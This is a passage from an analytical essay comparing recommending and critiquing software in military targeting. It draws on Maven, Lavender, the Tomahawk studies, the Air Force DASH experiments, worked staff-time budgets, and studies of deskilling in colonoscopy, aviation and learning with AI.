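Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which a few especially deadly attacks could produce. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could also be due to chance, given these numbers.

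Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

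The records are uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier Airwars count of 61 events since 2007 in which US action had allegedly harmed civilians. For 31 of them, either US Africa Command had confirmed the harm or Airwars had found at least two credible sources.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role. He found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, but the figures cannot show that it increased harm either. They are consistent with software that recommended more targets to commanders who had just received permission to strike more. Software that critiqued plans would not have supplied the additional targets.

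Early versions of Maven were also poor at recognition. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. It is unclear whether "accuracy" means the share of real objects that the software found, in which case it missed most of them, or the share of its labels that were right, in which case most of its proposals were false.

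### Critics of plans and courses of action

Software critics came to military planning through air campaigns. INSPECT, which researchers at the University of Southern California built in the 1990s, checked plans that staff had written as a hierarchy, from the campaign's objectives down to the tasks meant to achieve them. This structure lets software find some faults without much knowledge of the enemy. In a hypothetical plan, a critic could report that the objective "stop fuel reaching the northern front" has no task beneath it, or that two tasks need the same tanker aircraft at the same hour. It could not tell whether cutting off the fuel would stop the enemy's advance unless someone had supplied rules about that too.

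In 1999 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran trials of systems that critiqued courses of action for ground forces. The evaluators scored the software by comparing its comments with those of military experts. Such scores measure how much of an expert's knowledge the software has captured, but not whether a staff would write a better plan after reading the comments. The blood-bank researchers tested AIDA for that kind of improvement. In Nigeria, reviewers disagreed about whether a model's comments had improved the plans, which suggests that the two kinds of test can give different results.

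Canada's defence research agency was planning a similar critic at about that time. Irandoust wrote her survey to prepare for a project on critiquing courses of action in the "military estimate", the procedure by which a staff analyses a mission and compares ways to accomplish it. She also reports the argument that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because it stays private. This may matter more in a headquarters than in a clinic, since a major could correct a weak plan before a colonel saw it. But the criticism is no longer private if the software logs every alert for senior officers to read.

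Language models have revived the idea of software that critiques plans. Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor, uses several AI agents to point out problems in a staff's draft plan. The agents can read ordinary prose, so planners don't have to enter the plan as a hierarchy. However, agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, so their agreement could amount to a single opinion. The project also aims to generate courses of action, so if planners ask for a draft first and criticism afterwards, the software will be critiquing its own recommendation.

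In 2022 CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, proposed critiquing software designed to reduce civilian harm. Its suggestions include AI that warns of civilians who have moved into the area, changes since the collateral damage estimate, and protective symbols such as a red cross. Another tool would warn that the object in view may not be the one staff originally identified. The crew at Kunduz had no such warning. These tools would run in the minutes before a strike, so they could catch changes since the nomination but would come late for an error in the original folder.

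### Where the Tomahawk designers decided not to recommend

A design team can choose the software's role separately for each step of a task, as Cummings and Guerlain did for weapon control in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight, and expected that one strike might involve 128 missiles. When an unplanned target appeared, a controller would have to pick a missile and send it there.

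The researchers drew the task as a decision ladder, a diagram the engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1976. The left side goes up from the first alert through the analysis of the situation. At the top, the controller compares options and predicts their consequences. The right side goes down through the steps that carry out the decision. Between the steps, the diagram records what the controller knows by that point. Automating a step creates a shortcut across the ladder, so the designer can see what knowledge the controller will no longer acquire.

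Software can find missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead by following fixed rules. With 128 missiles to consider, this search would overwhelm a person, and the controller loses no knowledge needed later if the software does it. Choosing the best candidate is different because "best" is ambiguous and may depend on facts the software lacks. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, or one missile's communications might be failing. A controller who only approved the software's choice might never use such facts.

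Cummings and Guerlain then tested whether software should rank the candidate missiles. Sixty-four engineering students each solved two problems on paper, one with a plain table of missiles and one with a table that also had a circle for each candidate, shaded from white (poor fit) to black (best fit). For half the students, the problem with circles included intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not use and that made its top choice wrong.

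The students decided significantly faster with the circles. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.222), but those who saw a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those who saw a correct one (p = 0.024). This last result is less reliable than it looks because the researchers used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired answers from the same people, whereas different students saw the correct and wrong rankings. The wrong ranking also always came with extra intelligence, so the problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain accept that the test does not establish cause and effect.

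They decided that the first full prototype would find the candidate missiles automatically and show them unranked, and that they would reconsider after watching people use it. Even this design relies on the software to find the candidates. If a missile's fuel record is wrong, the search will leave it out and the controller will not see it as an option.

Maven now ranks strike assets, a feature that Cummings and Guerlain left out. Its algorithms and users differ from those of the Tomahawk system, and a ranking may be worth the risk when seconds count. But the Tomahawk analysis gives a reason for the design choice at each step, and a buyer could ask Palantir to do the same. The analysis also takes the target as given, because the controller receives it over a data link. A decision ladder for target nomination would need to include "what is this building used for?" near the top, and a label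 in a yellow box would let the user skip that question.

### Tests with users and claims by makers

Of these military systems, only the paper version of the Tomahawk aid, a student exercise from the early 2000s, appears to have a published experiment comparing people's decisions with and without it. Maven Smart System has far more users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes that figure to a Pentagon official in September, up from about 20,000 in May 2025.

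The best public evidence on Maven's performance comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large saving in labour if the two cells did comparable work, but it does not show how many of the targets were correct. CSIS also writes that the software can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but cites no test of either.

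Other claims come from people with a stake in the system. Manson quotes an unnamed official who credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that people would look back on Iran as the first large operation that AI had made "substantially more productive". These claims concern speed and output, which a recommending aid improves most readily, as the Tomahawk students showed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

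The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. The students with the wrong ranking had just passed a quiz on reading the table and had the contrary intelligence in front of them, but many probably had little reason to think the circles were wrong until they weighed them against that intelligence. Analysts who use Maven have more experience, but the fact that contradicts a label may be in a system they have not opened.

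## Budgeting the time that critiquing takes

Makers of targeting software mostly advertise its speed, and the students who saw ranked Tomahawk missiles did decide faster. A critiquing system is slower because a person has to produce a solution before the software can check it. Anyone choosing between the two designs needs to estimate the extra time and know which parts of it they can cut without losing the check.

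### Time per nomination

Let b be the minutes an analyst takes to build a nomination, v the minutes to verify one that software has proposed, a the average number of alerts per nomination, and h the minutes to handle an alert. Then

time with a recommending aid = v

time with a critic = b + a × h

Suppose that building a nomination takes 30 minutes, verifying one properly takes 10, and handling an alert takes 5. These values are invented. The critic from the earlier example, also invented, produced 128 alerts on 1,000 nominations, so the alert rate a is 0.128.

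| Design | Minutes per nomination | Staff hours per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 30 + 0.128 × 5 = 30.64 | 511 |
| Recommending aid, with proper verification | 10 | 167 |
| Recommending aid, with approval in 20 seconds | 0.33 | 5.6 |

The critic takes 344 more hours than the recommending aid with proper verification. Nearly all of that is building time, since handling the alerts takes only about 11 of the 511 hours. Halving the number of alerts would save only about five hours, so the main reason to have fewer is that staff would give more attention to each one. The five minutes per alert is an average. If an analyst spent two more hours investigating each of the 32 correct alerts, that would add 64 hours, though they would probably be the most useful hours in the campaign.

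The time a critic adds depends on what staff do now, so a vendor could honestly quote either a small or a large increase. If analysts already build every nomination by hand, the critic adds 11 hours to the 500 they already spend. If they use a recommending aid, switching to the critic triples their work.

The least certain value is v. Setting it at ten minutes assumes that an analyst can verify a nomination in a third of the time it takes to build one. To verify that a building is a weapons cache, the analyst has to trace where each report came from and look for evidence against the label, which is much of the work of building the nomination. If verification took 25 minutes, the recommending aid would take 417 hours and its advantage would shrink to 94 hours. A recommending aid saves the most time when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as when choosing a missile with enough fuel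 and the right warhead.

### Approval in 20 seconds

Approving 1,000 proposals at 20 seconds each takes under six hours, 161 hours less than verifying them properly, and all of that saving comes from skipping verification. If proper verification would catch half of the 40 flawed nominations in the invented campaign, staff who skipped it would save about eight hours for each flawed nomination they would otherwise have caught.

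One of the unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender, the system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He used that time to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. Longreads (2024) excerpts the original investigation, which Yuval Abraham wrote for the magazine +972. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts.

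The officers also said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that means one entry in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 mistakes. Checking that the target is male would catch any women listed by mistake but miss any man the software had wrongly linked to Hamas.

Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The reply did not mention the 20 seconds. In a longer statement, since updated, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst cannot rely solely on either Lavender or the Gospel to identify a target, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. A separate commander then decides whether to strike.

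*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) argues that both accounts may be right, because the military describes how the process should work and the officers describe how people used it in the first weeks of the war. That is plausible, but the evidence of how they used it is still a few anonymous interviews. The military could test this explanation by publishing how long analysts spent on each record. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

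Another intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. We can use the formula to examine that claim. At 10 minutes each, 37,000 entries would take about 6,200 hours, or a month for 20 analysts working ten-hour days. With those invented values, the review is slow but possible, provided the commander accepts a slower start or assigns more analysts.

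### What hurried strike planners did

A deadline can change whether staff use a recommendation when the choice is theirs. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this with a simulated Tomahawk planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants matched missiles on several ships to planned missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment, and participants also tried to assign the missiles most likely to hit to the most important missions. They could work by hand or have the software produce a complete plan, which always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best one available.

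Each participant had five minutes to plan each of two strikes. Three and a half minutes into one of them, a message reversed the order of priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of calling on the software were twice as high in that scenario (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half the planners would have called on it without the time pressure, doubled odds would mean two-thirds did so under pressure. Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequence of steps people followed changed significantly.

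Boussemart and colleagues analysed only 16 people, most of them students, so they could easily have missed a moderate change in strategy. Participants also scored higher on their second plan, which suggests they were still learning the task. Because the software's plans never broke a fixed requirement, the experiment cannot show how much using the software more would hurt results when it is wrong.

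The participants' accounts suggest that the choice depended partly on effort. Some refused to use an algorithm they did not know and had heard was imperfect. Several others said afterwards that they should have used it when the priorities changed, but had been under too much pressure to think. The best score under pressure came from someone who took the software's plan and changed one pair of missiles.

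If a critiquing aid can also supply a replacement on request, analysts may write their own nominations on a quiet day and ask for the software's version when a deadline approaches. The time budget should therefore assume that analysts will use it as a recommending aid when they are busiest, unless the designers remove that option.

### Machine-generated plans in the Air Force experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies built tools to help battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The table shows the published results from the second and third experiments.

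| Experiment | Measure | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Time | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2 | Usable plans | No figure | "On par" with people; 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3 | Time | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH 3 | Usable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The speeds in DASH 2 come from a general's remarks to reporters. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divides the time by the number of plans and gets a 400-fold difference. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. His figure may include the time a person takes to use the software, which would explain much of the gap between the two figures.

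The general also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. Subtle errors raise v, because a reviewer needs more time and expertise to find them than to notice a tank assigned to an air mission. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, adds that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

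Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Verifying 6,000 solutions at ten minutes each would take 1,000 staff hours, and even 20 seconds each would take 33 hours. In practice a battle manager would look at the first few on the list, so the software's ranking would determine which solutions anyone considered. The software could check its solutions against fixed rules before displaying them, which takes no staff time, but this would not catch problems that the rule writers overlooked.

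In DASH 3, the best tool produced twice the share of usable plans that people did, which seems to reverse the usual argument for having people plan first, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the participants' training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them an hour and about 20 pages of new documents. The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, whose developers had first reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts for the software. The time formula leaves out this preparation, which would add little time per nomination if spread over 1,000 similar ones but could take longer than the planning in an unfamiliar crisis.

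The software's task also left out weather. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the organisers simulated it by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield. The 97% therefore does not show that the software had overcome the kind of error the general described after DASH 2. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, but such outputs still take time to check.

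*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that a follow-up experiment in May 2026 again showed faster decisions, but that Ohlund said the analysis was unfinished. None of these figures measures the time it takes to nominate a target. DASH 2 started with an identified target and tested the choice of weapon to strike it, and software can look up the constraints on that choice.

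### Shortening the parts

Building takes 30 of the critic's 30.64 minutes, so changing how and when staff build nominations saves the most staff time. Running the checks faster still shortens how long a target waits, which matters separately from staff hours.

Suppose a critic runs ten checks that each take two minutes of searching. If the checks run one after another when the analyst submits the nomination, the analyst waits 20 minutes. If they run at the same time, the analyst waits two minutes. If most of them run in the background while the analyst is still writing, as in Penda's clinical critic, the analyst waits only for the checks that need the finished nomination. Checks that depend on one another cannot all run at once. For example, the critic has to identify which building a report refers to before it can search for other records about that building.

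People can also work in parallel. Three analysts could divide one nomination into location, function and military purpose, and finish in perhaps 12 minutes instead of 30. Total staff time would rise from 30 minutes to 36 because they have to coordinate. Each analyst would also see less of the evidence, so somebody has to check that the parts agree.

Preparing targets in advance lets staff build the folders when they have time to spare. If analysts finish 1,000 folders before a campaign and need five minutes to recheck each one on the day, the day's work falls from 511 hours to about 94, including the alerts. The total rises, because staff spent 500 hours earlier and will have prepared some targets that nobody strikes. The folders also go out of date. A critic can help by searching for new evidence every night and alerting an analyst only when a site has changed, so that staff spend their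 rechecking time on the folders most likely to be wrong.

Another way to save time is to ask the person for less than a full solution. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could see the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing participants' reported mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although participants found them more helpful. Asking both kinds worked no better than asking only about assumptions.

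If such questions took two minutes per nomination (an invented figure), a recommending aid with proper verification would take 200 hours instead of 167, still far less than the critic's 511. But the participants in this experiment were still responding to the software's plan, so the questions may protect people less well than forming their own judgement would. Mental effort is also an imperfect guide to time, since an easy question can still take a while to answer.

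For target nomination, the analyst could instead record a short judgement before seeing the software's label, such as "two-storey building, probably a shop, low confidence". This might take a minute. The software could still search the images, and the analyst would have their own opinion to compare with its label.

### When dynamic targeting leaves no room

A design is usable only if each decision takes less time than is available. Suppose a mobile missile launcher will stay in view for 12 minutes. An analyst who needs 30 minutes to build a nomination cannot use a critic that waits for a finished one, but could verify a recommending aid's proposal in 10. If the launcher will be gone in five minutes, there is not enough time to verify a proposal properly either. The aid would still display an answer, but the staff would have no additional evidence that it was right.

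In the shortest cases, therefore, neither design provides a proper check on the proposal. The commander can hold fire or rely on criteria and checks that staff prepared beforehand. A few automatic checks, such as comparing the coordinates with the no-strike list, can still run in seconds, and a person can record a one-line judgement first.

Cox, a former military lawyer, points out in a comment on Elliott's article that existing procedures already shorten the checks in this way. In dynamic strikes, somebody outside the operations centre makes a quicker estimate of collateral damage, and strikes in defence of troops require no formal estimate. In his reply, Elliott accepts this for cases of immediate need, such as when troops are at risk.

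### Cases where staff could have waited

In the first 100 hours of its air campaign in Gaza in October 2023, Israel struck what it said were 3,600 targets, or about 36 an hour. In his reply to Cox, Elliott argues that many of these targets were probably not urgent. Israel had no ground troops in Gaza then, so the main threat was rocket fire, and he doubts that all the sites were active launchers. Cox had written in his comment that a lawyer cannot always review every target in fighting on this scale, and had warned against relying on unnamed sources. There is no public list of the targets that would show how many could have waited.

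The pace alone does not prove that proper checking was impossible. At 36 targets an hour, with the invented times, a critiquing system would need about 18 analysts at a time, or some 55 over three shifts. Properly verifying proposals would need six at a time. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty and finds it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that rate. But by his figures, each lawyer would have nearly 17 minutes per target if every target needed only one lawyer, so his argument depends more on the exhaustion and anger of those days than on the time available.

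The strike on the school in Minab is a clearer case, if officials are right that the pace of the first day cut short the checking. Checking that day's 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each would occupy about 21 analysts around the clock. But the list was years old and the site was a fixed compound, so staff could have checked it in the weeks before. Surprise is a good reason to strike air defences in the first hour of a war, but it does not explain why nobody had rechecked the other sites beforehand. A commander could also have postponed striking any site that staff had not checked.

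At Kunduz, headquarters had about a minute to check the coordinates. A pause would not have exposed anyone to fire from the hospital, but it could have endangered the troops the crew had set out to help, and headquarters would have had to weigh that risk with the electronic link down.

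## Keeping the skill that critiquing depends on

The time budget assumed that an analyst can build a sound nomination in half an hour. A critiquing aid depends on that ability, and a recommending aid needs an analyst who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after working with an aid, would therefore weaken either design.

An analyst who works with a critiquing aid still practises building every nomination. With a recommending aid, the analyst practises judging proposals only by verifying them, so someone who approves each one in 20 seconds gets almost no practice. This makes deskilling more likely with a recommending aid, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose or how fast.

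### Three reasons for doing worse alone

People may do worse without an aid because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or stopped making the effort to use it. In an invented example, three analysts miss that two reports came from one informant. Ruth used to trace reports to their origin but has forgotten how. Tom joined after the software arrived and never learned. Lena knows how but assumed the software would catch the problem. Ruth needs a refresher, Tom needs to be taught from the beginning, and Lena needs a reason to check for herself.

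A researcher who tests them only once, on the day the software breaks down, will see all three make the same mistake. To tell the causes apart, the researcher needs scores from before the software arrived and from well after it was removed, and few studies have both.

### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They then turned it on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

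*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

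The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. Eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

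On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. In a randomized trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have been about 34% if the doctors and the kind of patient had stayed the same. Either the doctors had become less thorough even with the software on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second possibility would explain part of the supposed deskilling.

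Much of the fall also came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the largest falls, at the clinics with the highest starting rates, could be regression to the mean, where an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

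Even if the software caused the whole fall, the study could not show whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort, because they were still using the software on other days. Replying to letters about the paper, its lead researchers describe the work as hypothesis-generating.

### What happened after clinics removed the software

A Norwegian trial came closer to separating the two. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used detection software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

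| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest loss is possible. The evidence for the less experienced group is weaker because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

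Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may have been temporary, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. But the software had not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so a difference in outlook between the two teams is a less likely explanation for the conflicting results.

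The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study, by Okumura and colleagues. It covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Detection without the software did not decline after the centre introduced it, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors were using the software for other patients, so the study directly conflicts with the Polish result. However, the team included the software's developers, and doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons.

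The editorial also mistakenly states that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced ones. Together, the three studies provide little evidence of lasting skill decay in experienced doctors, but a temporary drop in effort remains plausible.

### Pilots who notice a fault but cannot trace it

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. The Flight Safety Foundation cites 1971 research that found well-learned hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments, were "surprisingly resistant to forgetting" even after four months without practice. Thinking skills may be less durable. Casner's team put 16 pilots in a simulator and made instruments such as the altimeter fail. The pilots usually noticed a problem but were poor at working out the cause, according to Inside Science.

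Casner's own explanation is that airlines are "not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting". If so, some of the pilots never acquired the skill. A single simulator session cannot show whether a pilot was better at it ten years earlier.

Katherine Volz (2018) argues in *Cognitive skill degradation* that planning skills may fade, as physical skills do, once software does the work and pilots stop practising. In her experiment with Michael Dorneich, also described in their *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, people performed flight-planning calculations five times, two weeks apart. One group worked by hand throughout, one used automation, and one alternated between the two.

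This design suits the question better than a single test because it follows the same people for eight weeks and includes occasional manual work as a possible remedy. But the manual group may improve with practice, so a gap between groups at the end would not prove that skill had decayed. Each person's change from the first session is a better measure.

### Learning with and without AI help

Most randomized studies of learning involve people who do not yet have the skill. In a study of about 1,000 high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. The table gives results from other studies.

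| Learners | What they did with AI | Unaided result, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Learned a new programming library | 17% lower on a quiz |
| 211 people in a supervised study | Studied with an assistant | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations |
| 585 adults | Practised fractions | 71% correct against 77% |
| 168 adults | Answered reading questions | 76% correct against 89% |
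| 55 programming students | Wrote code | 48% accurately recalled a line of their own code, against 85% |

The first two results come from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews such experiments. The two results on fractions and reading come from Liu, Christian and colleagues, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). The last comes from *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026).

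Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning after about ten minutes and gave everyone three more problems. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of these problems, and the others skipped 1%. Skipping could reflect reduced effort, and the experiment cannot show lasting harm because nobody tested the participants again later.

In the fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. The programming study gives better evidence of a failure to learn. The group with AI scored lower on a retention quiz immediately after the session, and the gap was the same 48 hours later, which suggests that these students learned less rather than forgot faster.

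The study with a gain of 0.27 shows that AI can also help people learn, and most of that gain lasted a week. Its participants gained most when they used the assistant to explain concepts, though again they chose this themselves. Similarly, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reports better quality measures among those who had trained with detection software.

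The learning experiments cannot show skill decay, because none of them tested a skill that participants had mastered before using the aid. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise warns that such results alone do not establish a durable loss of skill. For a targeting staff, the experiments are more informative about new analysts than about experienced ones.

### Whether a critic teaches

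Supporters of critiquing systems argue that people keep their skill by doing the work, and learn when an alert corrects a step they have just taken. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports the closest test. People chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Some questions came with AI help, and later questions tested the same fact without it.

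The measure of learning is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. Someone who rises from 60% to 70% correct has gained 10 of a possible 40 points, a score of 0.25. The table compares each kind of help with two kinds of feedback that people received after answering without AI.

| AI help in the experiment | Learning with the AI help | Told only right or wrong | Told right or wrong, with the reason |
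|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the person chose | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation after the person chose | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation, before the person chose | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved the decision at hand. But only people given an explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than people told just whether they were right or wrong, and the result held when Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment. People did not learn from committing to an answer first if the software then showed its own answer.

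A comparing critic that shows its solution after the analyst commits works much like the help in the second row. A rule-testing critic that explains a fault and leaves the analyst to repair it is closer to the feedback in the last column. The match is imperfect because that feedback was always correct and included confirmation of right answers, whereas a critic raises false alarms and its silence is only weak evidence that the analyst is right. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on low-stakes questions, and the test measured only immediate learning.

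Evidence from an actual critic is less clear. *VizCrit* (2026) tested a critic for visual design with 36 novices, who were shown either textbook principles, the locations of problems, or suggested solutions. Solutions were predicted to hinder learning, but learning did not differ significantly between the groups. A study this small could miss a sizeable difference, however. Those who saw solutions considered themselves more creative, but experts rated their designs no more creative than the others'.

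Tests of the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, the teaching program related to the blood-bank critic, can show that checking software helps people learn in a course, but not that qualified staff learn from alerts during a shift. The most relevant sign of learning in daily work is the fall in red first responses at Penda Health's clinics, though the clinical officers may only have learned what the software checks for.

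However, people may rely on the critic to do the checking. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammography in which physicians detected less when they expected support from software. An analyst who expects a critic to compare dates may likewise stop comparing them, even while still writing the whole nomination. People who use a critic may therefore keep the skill of building a solution but lose the habit of checking it.

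That loss is not always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a task less because a tool reliably does it. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Analysts can probably become slower at comparing coordinates by eye without harm, but they need to remember how to establish what a building is used for, because the critic may have no rule that covers it.

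### The missing measurements for intelligence analysts

None of these researchers tested intelligence analysts, so the claim that targeting software deskills them is extrapolated from other jobs. Even in medicine, the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one study with direct evidence of skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one. That count leaves out the Norwegian trial, but it shows how little evidence there is to extrapolate from.

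The comparison with endoscopists may understate the risk. A laboratory can examine a growth an endoscopist removes and report whether it was an adenoma. Analysts may never get such an answer, so they have less chance to notice a decline. A command would also need a record of how well its analysts worked before the software arrived. If nobody kept one, the best substitute is to test the analysts now and repeat the test after the next change to the software.

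### Unaided cases, tests and feedback

Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling work with the software switched off and recording performance separately with and without it. Casner's team recommends extra practice in flight or in a simulator. Both recommendations are sensible, but they don't come from trials showing that such practice preserves skill.

The added time depends on the design. At the invented times from the previous section, building one nomination in 20 without the recommending aid would add about 17 hours per 1,000 nominations. A critic could withhold its alerts on one nomination in 20 until the analyst signs, then show them before the nomination goes to the board. This would add almost no time and reveal how many detectable faults analysts leave when working alone.

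Withholding the critic's alerts tests analysts only on faults that the critic can find. Periodic tests can cover other faults by using old folders for which later evidence has settled what the target was. These tests should include sound nominations as well as flawed ones, because an analyst who called every folder flawed would get full marks on a test with only flawed ones. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment with 289 medical students. In one part of the later test, the correct answer to every case was "positive", so a student could score higher either by recognising the disease or by simply saying "positive" more often.

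One person's scores are also unreliable. An analyst who normally finds 80% of flaws would score 14 or lower on a test of 20 flawed folders about one time in five, with no change in ability. An apparent fall to 70% is therefore weak evidence that one analyst has lost skill, though the same average fall across 20 analysts would be hard to explain by chance. To separate effort from skill, a command could tell analysts before half of the test cases that no software will check their work. If they do much better on those cases, they still have the skill.

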